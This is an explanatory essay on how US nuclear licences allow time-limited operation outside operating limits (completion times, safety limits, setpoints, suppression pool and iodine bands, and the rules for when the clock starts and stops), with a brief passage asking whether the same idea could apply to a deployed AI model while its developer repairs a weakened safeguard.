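# Time-limited operation outside safety limits: completion-time rules in engineering and their use for AI

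## Why operation outside a limit is ever allowed

Operators of nuclear plants, aircraft, power grids and chemical plants work under written limits, many of which include a grace period. During this period, which lasts hours or days, they may keep operating without meeting a requirement, provided someone is fixing the fault. Grace periods apply to operating limits and equipment requirements, but never to safety limits, the outer values that protect physical barriers such as the metal casing of reactor fuel. US nuclear licences set out grace periods in great detail, including for a broken diesel generator.

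A reactor needs electricity to cool its fuel, even after it has shut down. The electricity normally comes from the grid. If the grid fails, emergency diesel generators start. Many plants have two, each supplying its own set of pumps, valves and instruments. Engineers call such a set a train, and either train alone can cool the reactor. Suppose one generator fails a test on a Monday morning. The operator has 72 hours to repair it, and the reactor may stay at full power during that time. If the generator still doesn't work on Thursday morning, the operator has to shut the reactor down. The 72-hour figure comes from an example in *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980), a letter from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to all power reactor licensees.

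The allowed times differ from plant to plant. In an example from *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, a Union of Concerned Scientists guide (Lochbaum, 2013), a plant may run for seven days with only one generator left and must shut down within 12 hours if none is left.

### Redundancy and the single-failure criterion

The second generator is there for redundancy. The plant has more equipment than the task needs so that a breakdown does not end the task. The single-failure criterion makes this a design rule by requiring a safety system to do its job even if any one of its parts fails. Before the plant runs, the designer has to show on paper that the system meets this requirement.

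The operating licence then has to keep the plant in the state the designer assumed. It does this through limiting conditions for operation (LCOs), which set the lowest equipment capability or performance level required for safe operation. According to the NRC letter, LCOs generally preserve the single-failure criterion by requiring every redundant component to be operable. With one generator taken apart, the plant no longer meets the criterion, because one more failure would leave it without emergency power. Read strictly, the criterion would forbid operation in that state.

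The NRC called the repair time a "temporary relaxation of the single failure criterion". Without this relaxation, every broken part and every planned overhaul of a safety system would force a shutdown. Plants required to have more redundant equipment would shut down more often, since two generators give roughly twice as many chances that one of them is broken. The relaxation is narrow because the design already assumed one failure, and the broken part is now that failure. If the grid fails while one generator is being repaired, the other can still carry the load, provided that nothing else breaks.

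Because of that proviso, most of the letter is about the rest of the plant. A component counts as "operable" only if its cooling water, lubrication, controls and power supply also work. While generator A is out, everything that generator B would have to power must be in working order. If a pump in train B is also broken, the 72 hours no longer apply and the operator has to begin shutting down, even though either fault alone would have allowed time for repair. The NRC used this general rule because there are too many possible pairs of faults to set a time limit for each.

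Some rules allow operation to continue even when the lost equipment is not a spare. Lochbaum gives the example of the accumulators in a Westinghouse plant, four tanks of water with dissolved boron, held under nitrogen pressure, that empty into the reactor if a large pipe breaks. Three are enough to cool the core at first, but the licence requires four because the accident analysis assumes that one tank's water runs out through the break. If one tank is out of service and the break is at one of the other three, only two tanks would deliver water to the core, and the plant could miss its cooling criteria without any further failure. The operator still has 24 hours to repair the tank, which can only be justified by how unlikely a large pipe break is on any given day.

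| Fault | What the operator may do | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One of two emergency diesel generators out | Repair within 72 hours | NRC |
| Both grid connections out, all emergency power working | Repair within 24 hours | NRC |
| Both containment spray systems out | Begin shutdown: off power within 1 hour, cold within 37 | NRC |
| Wrong boron concentration in one accumulator | Correct within 72 hours | Lochbaum |
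| One accumulator out for any other reason | Repair within 24 hours | Lochbaum |
| Two or more accumulators out | Shut down within 7 hours | Lochbaum |
| All three atmospheric dump valves (steam relief) out | Repair within 24 hours | Lochbaum |

The grid connections and the dump valves are odd entries because the operator still gets a day when all of the listed equipment is inoperable. Losing one layer of protection is tolerable for a day if another layer is known to be sound, and for the grid connections that other layer is the diesel generators. The NRC allowed the 24 hours only if both generators, and everything in both trains, were operable, because it wanted to rule out a set of outages that left the whole plant "in an unprotected condition".

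### The legal basis

The permission comes from one sentence of federal regulation. Under paragraph (c)(2) of section 50.36, *Technical specifications*, in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a licensee whose reactor does not meet an LCO must either shut the reactor down or take whatever "remedial action" its technical specifications allow until the LCO is met. The regulation sets no time limits. Those are in the technical specifications, which are an appendix to each plant's operating licence. The NRC publishes model texts for each vendor's reactors, such as *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021) for Westinghouse plants.

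The same section lists what needs an LCO in the first place. There are four criteria:

- instruments that detect serious deterioration of the pressure boundary around the reactor coolant;
- a process variable, design feature or operating restriction from which the accident analysis starts;
- equipment on the main path to stopping or limiting an accident;
- anything else that operating experience or risk assessment has shown to matter for public health and safety.

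A reactor that exceeds a safety limit, however, must shut down and may not restart until the Commission agrees.

This part of the law looks stable, even though the NRC proposed a very large revision of its reactor rules in July 2026. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would amend sections 50.34 and 50.46 but not 50.36. It would also amend the General Design Criteria, the appendix that contains the single-failure criterion, to let applicants depart from those criteria with a justification instead of a formal exemption. A future reactor might therefore have a different redundancy rule but the same rule about what to do when an LCO is not met. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) supported the proposal at a high level and noted that it still requires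 several layers of protection and adequate margins, but warned that dropping prescriptive requirements could introduce new weaknesses. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the NRC's chairman expects the final rule to reach the Commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### Why not stop at once

Operation outside a limit is allowed partly because a short time outside it adds little risk. The hazard rate is the probability of an accident per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A broken generator raises this rate, and the repair deadline limits how long it stays raised.

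Suppose, for illustration, that the grid fails once in ten years and each generator fails to start one time in fifty. If the two generators fail independently, a plant with both in service loses all power once in 25,000 years. With one generator out of service, it loses all power once in 500 years. Nobody would license a plant to run permanently at fifty times the normal hazard rate. But three days at that rate carry the same risk as 150 ordinary days, a probability of about 1 in 60,000.

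That sum assumes that the two generators fail independently. A common-cause failure is the failure of several redundant parts for one shared reason, such as contaminated fuel from the same delivery or a wrong setting that the same crew made on both machines. Suppose one generator failure in ten is of this sort. Then Monday's failed test raises the chance that the other generator will fail when needed from 2 percent to nearly 12 percent, and the three days carry almost six times the risk. If the crew had taken the first generator out for a planned overhaul, the chance would still be 2 percent. The NRC's letter put equipment failures and maintenance outages under the same kind of time limit, so an operator can't tell from the number of hours alone which of these two situations the plant is in, and someone has to find out why the first generator failed.

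Engineers use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how often a whole plant would have an accident. The model starts from events such as a grid failure or a pipe break and traces the sequences that could follow as each safety system works or fails. It uses failure rates to estimate the frequency of each sequence, then adds up the frequencies of those that end in an accident. An analyst can set one generator to "failed" and see how much the total rises. The estimate is accurate only if the failure rates are accurate and the model properly accounts for causes that can disable several systems at once.

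Regulators have come to rely more on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards said today's assessments are more mature than those that existed when the NRC first wrote its rule on plant changes, and supported using them to decide which changes an operator may make without asking the NRC first. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, a note for the law firm K&L Gates, called PRA largely complementary under the older licensing rules but central under Part 53, the new optional licensing route that the NRC affirmed in March 2026.

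The other reason is that stopping has risks and costs of its own. Shutting down a reactor means changing the state of the plant, which carries risk, and the fuel goes on producing heat afterwards, so the plant still needs the cooling and electrical power whose loss was the original concern. US law allows for such risks at fuel reprocessing plants. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a plant that exceeds a safety limit must take the corrective action in its specifications or shut down the affected process, unless doing so "would further reduce the margin of safety". Reactors have no such exception at a safety limit. An unmet LCO is less serious, though, and repairing a generator at steady power may well be safer than shutting down without it.

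A shutdown also costs the owner electricity sales and reduces supply to the grid, but the NRC's 1980 letter mentions neither. It justifies the repair time by the reliability of the system as a whole. Owners still have a financial interest in longer repair times, and regulators do sometimes extend them. For example, the NRC staff prepared a model application for plants built by Combustion Engineering to extend the repair time for one train of containment spray, which sprays water inside the reactor building after an accident, from 72 hours to seven days. The deadline reflects how much extra risk the regulator will accept, and the pump does not physically change when it passes. A longer deadline can therefore be perfectly reasonable, but it has to be justified by a risk argument rather than by convenience.

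### Three kinds of degradation

Lost redundancy, as with the generator, is the simplest case. The plant can still perform the safety function, but with less backup. As long as nothing else changes, each hour adds about the same risk as the hour before, and a successful repair returns the plant to exactly the condition it was in before the failure.

A parameter can be outside its allowed band even when all the equipment is present and working. Each accumulator in Lochbaum's example must hold between 7,853 and 8,171 gallons of water, at a nitrogen pressure of 385 to 481 pounds per square inch, with 1,900 to 2,100 parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons and so helps to prevent a chain reaction. The accident analysis starts from these values. Outside the band, the analysis no longer describes the plant, and how much that matters depends on how far outside the value is. Yet under the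 rule he describes, the operator has 72 hours whether the boron is slightly low or very low. Lochbaum ranks the parameters' importance by their time limits, placing boron last because it gets 72 hours while water volume gets 24. That is a reasonable first guess, but a time limit may also reflect how long a repair takes.

Some damage accumulates the longer equipment operates outside its limit. A transformer that carries more than its rated load runs hot, and the heat ages the insulation around its windings. Removing the load cools the transformer but does not reverse the aging. Giving each overload a fresh time allowance would be a mistake, because ten short overloads can use up as much of the insulation's life as one long one. The operator needs to keep a running total of this aging over the life of the equipment, whereas a generator repair needs only a deadline.

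Companies that offer AI models to the public also depend on safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering out misuse, and monitoring. These sometimes turn out to be weaker than their developers believed. May a deployed model keep running while its developer repairs such a safeguard, and if so, for how long?

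## Safety limits, operating limits and allowable values

How long an operator may keep running a plant depends first on which limit the plant has passed. A reactor has several limits for the same quantity, one inside another. The table lists them for the pressure in a boiling-water reactor, in pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure (psig). The outermost value is an example from the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text. The others are illustrative.

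| Limit | Pressure (psig) | What the gap to the next value down absorbs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | 1,325 | Pressure that still builds up after the trip, and errors in the accident model |
| Analytical limit | 1,100 | Instrument errors that a routine test cannot reveal |
| Allowable value | 1,091 | Drift and other instrument errors between tests |
| Trip setpoint | 1,070 | Swings in pressure during operation |
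| Operating limit | 1,020 | Small fluctuations and errors in the control room readings |
| Normal band | 990 to 1,010 | |

A trip is an automatic shutdown in which the control rods move into the core within seconds. To check the design, analysts assume that the reactor starts at its operating limit, that the pressure suddenly rises, and that the trip occurs at the analytical limit. The pressure keeps rising briefly because the rods take time to move and the fuel is still hot. The calculated peak pressure must stay below the safety limit.

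A higher starting pressure would give a higher peak, so the licence limits the starting pressure even though 1,021 psig would not itself cause damage. The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Relocation of the HPCI and RCIC Low Steam Line Pressure Isolation Functions* (2026), a draft industry proposal, quotes the NRC's policy on such starting values. The NRC presumes that the risk to the public is acceptably low while a plant stays within them. It no longer presumes this when a plant is outside them, but the plant is not necessarily in danger.

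### At the safety limit

General Electric's boiling-water reactors have four safety limits, according to the NRC's manual. Two apply to fuel power, under different conditions of pressure and flow. The other two apply to coolant pressure and the water level in the reactor vessel.

A grace period would make little sense here, as the fuel limits show. A time limit works against risk that builds up hour by hour but does very little against damage that can start within seconds. Nobody can observe fuel damage directly while the reactor runs, so the NRC limits a quantity that operators can calculate. At high pressure and flow this is the critical power ratio, the power at which a bundle of fuel rods might start to lose its cooling film of water, divided by the bundle's actual power, so a higher ratio is safer. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications General Electric BWR/4 Plants* distinguishes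 two ways the fuel's metal casing can fail. Corrosion and wear crack it gradually, and operators can measure the leaking radioactivity as it adds up. But if heat perforates the casing, the fuel has reached a threshold beyond which the casing may fail on a large scale.

The operating limit on the same ratio is stricter because the ratio drops during a sudden rise in reactor pressure. If the safety limit were 1.10 and the worst such event lowered the ratio by 0.20, the operator would have to stay above 1.30. A reactor that slips to 1.28 is undamaged but has lost some of its margin for an event that hasn't happened, so the licence can reasonably give the operator time to recover.

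If a reactor does pass a safety limit, paragraph (c)(1) of section 50.36 in the Code of Federal Regulations leaves the operator no such time. The operator must:

- shut the reactor down;
- notify the NRC;
- review the event and record its cause, along with the reasons for whatever will prevent a repeat;
- keep the reactor shut down until the Commission authorises a restart.

Even if the pressure falls back to normal within a minute, the reactor needs the Commission's permission to run again.

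The same paragraph covers the automatic devices that protect a safety limit. The owner must set them to correct the situation before the plant reaches the limit. If such a device is found not to work as required, the operator must take "appropriate action, which may include shutting down the reactor". So a fault in the protection can have a grace period even though the safety limit can't. For one group of valve controls, the Technical Specifications Task Force describes a standard 24-hour allowance for putting a failed instrument channel into its tripped state, so that it counts as already signalling for action.

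### Calculating a setpoint

If a pressure instrument reads low, the reactor trips late, so the setpoint has to be far enough below the analytical limit to cover the instrument's errors. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses the method for calculating this distance in International Society of Automation (ISA) standard 67.04.01. ISA published the standard in 2018 and republished it in 2025.

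Under the standard, engineers estimate each random error at the "95/95" level, which means they are 95 percent confident that their range covers at least 95 percent of the errors. One simple way is to test 59 instruments and take the largest error, because the chance that all 59 errors fall among the smallest 95 percent is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5 percent. If engineers have too little data, they may use a bounding estimate instead, but they must document its basis.

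Take a pressure transmitter with a span of 1,200 psi. Suppose it has three independent random errors: 6 psi for its basic accuracy, 4 psi for the equipment that technicians use to calibrate it, and 12 psi for drift between calibrations. Independent errors rarely all peak in the same direction at once, so engineers add their squares and take the root:

√(6² + 4² + 12²) = √196 = 14 psi

Suppose the transmitter also reads 5 psi low whenever the room is hot. Because this error is always in the same direction, engineers add it in full, for a total of 19 psi. The highest acceptable setting, or limiting trip setpoint, is then 1,100 − 19 = 1,081 psig. Adding all four errors directly would have given 27 psi and reduced the plant's operating range to cover a combination of errors that hardly ever occurs. The owner sets the instrument to 1,070 psig, which leaves another 11 psi of margin.

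The 12 psi for drift assumes that the instrument keeps drifting in one direction between calibrations. The manufacturer may specify a drift of 0.25 percent of span per six months, while the plant calibrates the instrument only every 24 months, so four periods of drift add up to 1 percent of span, or 12 psi. If each period's drift is independent of the others, the square-root rule gives only 6 psi, and the total allowance falls from 19 to about 14 psi. The NRC and the industry have discussed which calculation to use. According to the standard, a large estimate is cautious for choosing the setpoint because it leaves more room below the analytical limit, but a small estimate is cautious for judging a test result because a wide tolerance could hide a faulty instrument.

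In such a test, technicians apply a rising pressure to the instrument and note where it trips. The allowable value is the worst result at which the instrument still counts as working. The test can't detect the 5 psi error from heat, and the test equipment may be off by 4 psi, so in this example the allowable value is 1,100 − 9 = 1,091 psig.

An instrument that trips at 1,088 psig would pass, even though it has moved 18 psi from its setting. That is about twice the combined effect of the three random errors, which is 9 psi under the smaller drift estimate. The instrument may be faulty, and the calculation no longer reliably predicts how far it will move before the next test.

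For this reason the NRC now judges instruments by an as-found tolerance, a band on both sides of the setting, rather than by the allowable value. In this example the band would run from about 1,061 to 1,079 psig, and technicians who found the instrument at 1,088 psig would have to evaluate it immediately, before returning it to service. They would also have to evaluate an instrument that trips at 1,055 psig, because although tripping early is safe in itself, the instrument is not behaving as expected.

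Many older allowable values were not based on a consistent analysis of instrument error. The NRC reported that some plants may have operated outside the values in their licences because their setpoints were poorly chosen.

Margins can also be too narrow for everyday work. The Technical Specifications Task Force describes two steam-driven emergency pumps that must be ready whenever the reactor pressure is above about 150 psig. Automatic valves cut off their steam if the pressure falls below roughly 100 psig for one pump and 60 psig for the other. During a startup, the operator must put both pumps on standby within this window while several other jobs affect the pressure. If the pressure dips, the valves close and the operator has to start again. If it rises too fast, the plant no longer meets its licence, as happened at Hatch Unit 2 in April 2020. The task force wants to move the cut-off settings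 out of the technical specifications so that owners can widen the window. That seems reasonable, since the valves only protect the pump turbines and no accident analysis relies on them.

### The suppression pool

Some operating limits set a deadline for correcting a deviation but do not restrict its size, as with the boron in Lochbaum's accumulators. In model specifications for one General Electric design, the NRC (2001) allowed one hour to bring the pressure in the drywell, the space around the reactor vessel, back to 0.75 psig or less, and eight hours to bring the air temperature there back to 135 °F. An operator who misses either deadline has 12 hours to reach hot shutdown and 36 hours to reach cold shutdown. Neither rule limits how far the value may rise in the meantime, although high drywell pressure also shuts down the reactor automatically.

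The limits on the suppression pool include a maximum temperature. The pool is a large body of water inside the containment of a boiling-water reactor. If a pipe breaks or a relief valve opens, steam flows into the pool and condenses, which keeps the pressure in the containment down. A warm pool can absorb less heat before it stops condensing steam properly. Mintz (1989) gave the limits and the original reason for each in *BWR Suppression Pool Temperature Technical Specification Limits*, a General Electric report for plant owners.

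| Pool temperature | What the operator must do | Original reason for the value |
|---|---|---|
| Above the normal limit, typically 90 to 95 °F | Start cooling the pool; begin shutdown if it is not back within the limit in, typically, 24 hours | Warmest cooling water expected at the site |
| Above 110 °F | Shut the reactor down at once | Leaves time to lower the reactor pressure before the pool reaches 160 °F |
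| Above 120 °F, with the main steam lines closed after a shutdown | Lower the reactor pressure in a controlled way | A pipe break adds about 50 °F, and tests had shown complete condensation up to 170 °F |

The 110 °F value is a temporary upper limit that the pool may not exceed even during the 24 hours, so the operator has to keep measuring the temperature. An older plant specification in the NRC files requires a check at least once an hour while the pool is above its 90 °F limit. During tests that add heat to the pool, the upper limit is 105 °F and the operator must check every five minutes.

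The operator must shut down the reactor if the pool temperature passes 110 °F. Pool temperature is not one of the four safety limits, so paragraph (c)(1) does not require the operator to get the Commission's authorisation before restarting.

The normal limit originally came from the local climate, since a pool can't get colder than the water that cools it. Analysts then used it as the starting temperature in their accident calculations. An evaluation for the NRC noted that the pool's size assumes a starting temperature and water volume within prescribed limits. A pool at 105 °F is outside that assumption, so someone has to show that the containment would still withstand an accident.

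Mintz calculated how warm the pool could be at the start of a pipe break without the containment exceeding its design pressure or temperature. The limit was 120 °F for General Electric's Mark I containments, which covers the whole temporary band, but only 100 °F for Mark II and most Mark III containments. The calculation therefore doesn't show that those plants would stay within their design limits between 100 and 110 °F. It was cautious, because it assumed that each extra degree at the start raises the peak by a full degree, whereas ten extra degrees typically raise it by less than five. Exceeding a design limit also doesn't mean that the containment fails. Still, the upper value alone doesn't justify temporary operation at those plants, so the argument depends more on the time limit.

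The time limit makes it unlikely that a pipe breaks while the pool is warm. Suppose, for illustration, that a large enough pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation. The chance that it breaks during one 24-hour excursion is about 1 in 3.7 million. If the operator could leave the pool warm for a 90-day summer, the chance would be about 1 in 40,000.

This calculation works only if whatever warmed the pool is unrelated to the accident. A relief valve that sticks open sends steam from the reactor into the pool, so the warming may itself be the start of an accident, and twenty-four hours would then be far too long. But the pool would keep heating up, and at 110 °F the operator would have to shut down the reactor regardless of how much time was left.

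The NRC's *Issue 108 BWR Suppression Pool Temperature Limits* counted about 22 reported excursions since 1974, caused mainly by hot weather and tests of an emergency pump, and occasionally by operator errors and equipment failures. Only two led operators to begin a shutdown, at Quad Cities in August 1983 and at Cooper in July 1984. This suggests that a day is usually enough to cool the pool. The low number may slightly overstate how well the rule works, though, because Mintz reported that some owners had asked for emergency relief from the limit to keep their plants running.

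The owners wanted a higher normal limit, and Mintz's report justified 100 °F for all but one of the participating plants. Raising the normal limit is a bigger step than extending the 24 hours, because a pool may then stay at 100 °F all year. The accident analysis therefore has to hold at 100 °F without relying on the exposure being short. Mintz redid the containment calculations and listed further checks for individual plants, such as whether the emergency pumps that draw on the pool could handle warmer water. The limits of 110 and 120 °F did not change.

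### Iodine in the coolant

Pressurised-water reactors have a similar temporary band for radioactive iodine in the coolant. The iodine leaks through small defects in the fuel casing, and its concentration can jump when the power or pressure changes quickly. A shutdown can cause such a jump, so shutting down immediately is not clearly safer.

Operators combine the concentrations of different iodine isotopes into one figure, dose equivalent I-131. NuScale's *US460 Generic Technical Specifications*, for a small pressurised-water reactor, defines this as the concentration of iodine-131 that alone would give the same radiation dose as the five iodine isotopes present.

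The main worry is a broken tube in a steam generator, which would let coolant into the steam system and possibly into the air. The reactor may run indefinitely while iodine in the coolant is below the normal limit. Above that limit, US specifications typically allow 48 hours of operation if the concentration stays below a temporary limit many times higher than the normal one.

Suppose that the upper limit is fifty times the normal limit and that a tube breaks on average once in 500 years of operation. The dose outside the plant rises roughly in proportion to the concentration, so a break at the upper limit would give about fifty times the dose of a break at the normal limit. If analysts have calculated that dose and found it acceptable, the accident analysis still covers the plant. The chance of a break during the 48 hours is about 1 in 90,000, compared with 1 in 500 for a full year.

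The iodine band can be much wider than the pool's 15 or 20 degrees because the dose rises in proportion to the amount of iodine. In the pool, by contrast, steam may start to condense unstably above a certain temperature and put heavy loads on the walls. This concern originally led to the 110 °F limit, for plants whose steam pipes had plain open ends. Mintz noted that newer pipe ends, which spread the steam out, allow stable condensation at much higher temperatures.

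If there were only a time limit, an operator could run for 48 hours with any amount of iodine in the coolant, and a broken tube could give a dose that nobody had calculated. An upper limit on iodine prevents this, but the time limit is still needed because the operator could otherwise stay just below the upper limit for years, and a tube break at that concentration would eventually become quite likely.

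## How the clock starts, runs and stops

US reactor licences set out most grace periods in tables with three columns. The first gives a condition, which is one way the plant can fail to meet an LCO, and the others give the required action and the completion time. Early licences had no common format, and according to the NRC, owners and inspectors interpreted the requirements very differently. With the tables, an operator can find the plant's condition and read across to the action and the deadline.

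This example for a pump comes from the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants*:

| Condition | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| A. One pump inoperable | Restore the pump | 7 days |
| B. Action for condition A not completed in time | Reach hot standby, and | 6 hours |
| | reach cold shutdown | 36 hours |

In hot standby the reactor is shut down but its coolant is still at 350 °F or more. In cold shutdown the coolant is at 200 °F or less.

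Suppose the pump fails a test on a Monday, and at 10:00 the senior licensed operator on shift determines that the plant does not meet the LCO. The seven days start then. If the pump still doesn't work at 10:00 the following Monday, condition B applies as well. The reactor must reach hot standby by 16:00 that day and cold shutdown by 22:00 on Tuesday.

Both shutdown deadlines count from 10:00, so the operator has 36 hours in all, not 42. An operator who reaches hot standby in three hours has 33 hours left to cool the plant. Taking longer to reach hot standby doesn't extend the final deadline.

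The clock stops when the crew restores the pump or the plant reaches a state in which the LCO no longer applies. If the pump works again at 14:00 on the second Monday, the operator may abandon the shutdown. Before starting up a reactor with the pump already out, the operator must do a risk assessment, unless the specifications allow operation in that state for an unlimited time or make a specific exception.

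Some required actions have the completion time "Immediately", which the NRC defines as without delay and in a controlled manner. For example, if both neutron detectors for very low power fail, the operator must immediately open the breakers that supply the control rod drives. A fixed number of minutes could be too long for a quick job like this one, or could make an operator rush a slow job and disturb the plant's operation.

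The specifications also set deadlines for when a safety limit is exceeded, but only for shutting down. If coolant pressure exceeds its safety limit while the reactor is at power, the operator must bring the pressure back within the limit and reach hot standby within one hour.

### Why the clock starts at discovery

If the pump breaks on Saturday but nobody finds the fault until Monday, its seven days start on Monday. Starting the clock when the pump broke would require a date that often nobody knows. The time could also run out before anyone found the fault, and the operator would then have to shut down without a chance to repair the pump.

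The drawback is that the completion time excludes the time the fault went unnoticed. Because the clock starts only at the operator's determination, it also excludes any time the crew spends deciding whether a suspicious reading is real. An owner under commercial pressure has some reason to let that decision take longer.

The convention extends beyond older reactors. NuScale uses it for its new design, and the NRC's *Certificate of Compliance No. 1014 Appendix A* applies it to a spent fuel storage system, which has no reactor to shut down.

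Some clocks start only when two faults exist together, such as a failed diesel generator in one train and a failed pump in the other. The NRC gives the operator four hours from discovering both faults before the operator must also declare the first train's matching pump inoperable, because that pump has no emergency power.

Other clocks restart with every check. In one of the NRC's examples, a subsystem has failed and the operator has 72 hours to repair it. The operator must verify within the first hour that the subsystem is isolated from the rest of the plant, then again every eight hours, counting from the previous check. An instructor asked what happens if the subsystem is found not to be isolated halfway through an interval. NRC staff answered that the operator can't wait for the interval to end, because these checks are the basis for staying in that state. The staff asked the industry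 to comment on this interpretation. It seems right, since otherwise an operator could knowingly run without isolation for most of a shift.

### When more equipment fails

Suppose a second pump fails five days after the first, which is still broken. The table has no condition for two failed pumps, so a general rule applies and the operator must begin shutting down within an hour. The first pump's clock keeps running, and the second failure doesn't start a new seven-day period. If it did, a plant whose pumps kept failing would get more time than a plant with a single fault.

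If the crew repairs the first pump that afternoon, the operator can stop the shutdown, but the second pump is still out. Its deadline is the earlier of two dates:

- the original seven days plus 24 hours, counted from the first discovery;
- seven days from the discovery of the second failure.

Here the dates are day 8 and day 12, so the crew has until day 8. If the second pump had failed 12 hours after the first, the deadline would be day 7.5. The extra day gives the crew some time to deal with a new fault, without letting overlapping failures extend the outage repeatedly. The certificate for the fuel storage system has no such extension.

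Some tables allow separate entry, so each failed component gets its own clock. Suppose the completion time for valves is four hours, and one valve fails at 08:00 and another at 10:00. Normally both have to work by 12:00, unless the crew repairs the first one early enough to get an extension. With separate entry, the crew always has until 14:00 to repair the second valve.

The model text for the instruments that trip the reactor allows separate entry for each function, so a faulty pressure channel doesn't shorten the time allowed for a faulty neutron channel. This is reasonable because each function has its own spare channels. But an operator could have five faults at once and be within the deadline for each, even though no clock reflects their combined risk. One solution is for owners to recalculate completion times from the state of the whole plant.

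### Alternating faults

A plant can run indefinitely without meeting an LCO that covers two kinds of equipment. Suppose equipment X has a completion time of seven days and equipment Y has 72 hours. X fails on day 0. Y fails on day 6, and the crew repairs X half a day later. X fails again on day 8, which starts a new seven-day completion time, and the crew repairs Y half a day later. If this pattern continues, no completion time ever runs out, even though X or Y is always broken.

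The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Eliminate Second Completion Times Limiting Time From Discovery of Failure* (2005) traces the problem to discussions in 1991 between the NRC and the first plants to use the new format. The NRC's remedy was a second completion time, which started when the plant first failed to meet the LCO and ran until the plant met it again. The NRC generally set this cap at the sum of the two individual times, but the cap for electrical distribution was longer.

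| Equipment under one LCO | Individual completion times | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection; diesel generator | 72 hours; 72 hours | 6 days |
| Containment spray train; containment cooling train | 72 hours; 7 days | 10 days |
| Steam supply to an auxiliary feedwater pump; auxiliary feedwater train | 7 days; 72 hours | 10 days |
| AC distribution subsystem; vital AC bus or DC subsystem | 8 hours; 2 hours | 16 hours |

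The task force wanted to remove the caps because they almost never mattered. The faults have to overlap for the alternation to continue, and other rules restrict overlaps. A plant may run for only 12 hours with both a grid connection and a generator out. With two auxiliary feedwater trains out, the operator has to start shutting down immediately, so the feedwater cap could never take effect. But the containment cap could force a shutdown with three of four trains working, even though two are enough.

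The caps also made it harder to extend completion times on the basis of risk calculations. If an owner extended one of the individual times, the cap grew by the same amount. In 2001 and 2002 the NRC objected to adding a time from a risk calculation to one from a traditional engineering analysis. It later accepted the sums, but by then the task force preferred to drop the caps. The task force argued that two newer forms of oversight served the caps' purpose better. The maintenance rule requires owners to monitor their equipment and to assess the risk from all equipment out of service before they do maintenance, and the NRC's Reactor Oversight Process tracks how often important safety equipment is unavailable.

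In March 2003 the NRC objected that the guidance for the maintenance rule was too general to ensure that every owner would control the cumulative risk. The eventual compromise includes a warning in the model text that endless alternation contradicts the basis of the completion times, and it requires owners to have administrative controls that limit the total time. The NRC's *Status of TSTF 439* (2006) accepted this and acknowledged that the technical specifications no longer contain a specific limit.

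The case for removal is strongest for auxiliary feedwater, where the cap had no effect. It is weaker for the power supplies, since 12 hours is plenty of time for a second fault to begin before the first is fixed. Inspectors also lost a fixed limit they could check against the calendar. But such a sequence of faults is so unlikely that the loss is probably small.

With or without the cap, the count starts again from zero if a plant meets the LCO even for an instant. A pump that breaks every week and takes three days to repair each time never exceeds its seven-day limit, but it is out of service for over 40 percent of the year. Only the broader monitoring would detect this.

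Plants have adopted the change slowly. The NRC's *Revision of AP1000 GTS Section 1.3, Completion Times* (2014) dates the approval to 1 December 2005 and lists all five sets of standard specifications as affected. Comanche Peak's owner applied for the change in December 2006, and the NRC later removed the caps there. Duke Energy's *Supplement to the Application to Revise Technical Specifications to Adopt TSTF-439* (2021) shows that the company was still seeking the change for four plants fifteen years after the approval.

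### A clock that adds up minutes

The NRC does count repeated excursions together for one quantity, the axial flux difference, which compares the power in the top half of the reactor core with the power in the bottom half. Some Westinghouse plants must keep it within a narrow target band. If the power stays lopsided, xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, builds up unevenly in the core. The uneven xenon keeps disturbing the power for hours after the operator corrects the difference. Restarting the clock with every excursion would not account for this lasting effect.

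Under the NRC's rule, a reactor between 50 and 90 percent power may spend a total of one hour outside the band in any 24 hours. Between 15 and 50 percent power, each minute outside the band counts as half a minute. Suppose the reactor is outside the band for 25 minutes from 08:00 and 20 minutes from 13:00, both at 80 percent power, and for another 20 minutes in the evening at 40 percent. The total is 25 + 20 + 10 = 55 minutes. The operator has only five minutes of the hour left to use before 08:00 the next morning, when the first excursion starts to drop out of the 24-hour window.

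If the total passes one hour while the reactor is above 50 percent power, the operator has 30 minutes to bring it below 50 percent, even if the flux difference is already back in the band. Repairing a pump ends its clock, but correcting the flux difference doesn't remove the minutes already counted. Below 50 percent, the reactor may stay outside the band for any length of time, and the half-minutes matter only when the operator wants to raise the power again.

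Even during the allowed hour, the difference must always stay within a second, wider set of limits when power is between 50 and 90 percent. These limits work like the 110 °F limit on the suppression pool. At 90 percent power or more, the operator has 15 minutes to return to the band and, if that fails, another 15 to reduce power below 90 percent.

During calibration of the neutron detectors, the reactor may spend up to 16 hours outside the band without any of that time counting toward the one-hour allowance, provided it stays within the wider limits. This is sixteen times that allowance, so damage is very unlikely to begin at one hour.

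### The time before discovery

Completion times limit only how long a known fault may last. Regular tests, which the NRC calls surveillances, limit how long a fault can go undetected. Equipment that fails its test does not meet the LCO.

Suppose the tests are a time T apart, a fault is equally likely to arise at any moment between them, and only the next test can reveal it. A fault that arises at time t after the last test goes unseen for T − t. The average over all values of t is

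(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (T − t) dt = T/2

If the crew then uses the full completion time C, the fault lasts T/2 + C on average.

Westinghouse plants have four neutron channels that trip the reactor if its power is too high. When one fails, the operator has 72 hours to put that channel into its tripped state. Different tests reveal different faults in these channels. The test intervals below are the NRC's model values, which owners may change under an approved programme.

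| Test | Interval | Average time unseen | Average total with 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the channels' readings | 12 hours | 6 hours | 3¼ days |
| Compare with the measured heat output | 24 hours | 12 hours | 3½ days |
| Inject a test signal | 184 days | 92 days | 95 days |
| Full calibration | 18 months | 9 months | 9 months and 3 days |

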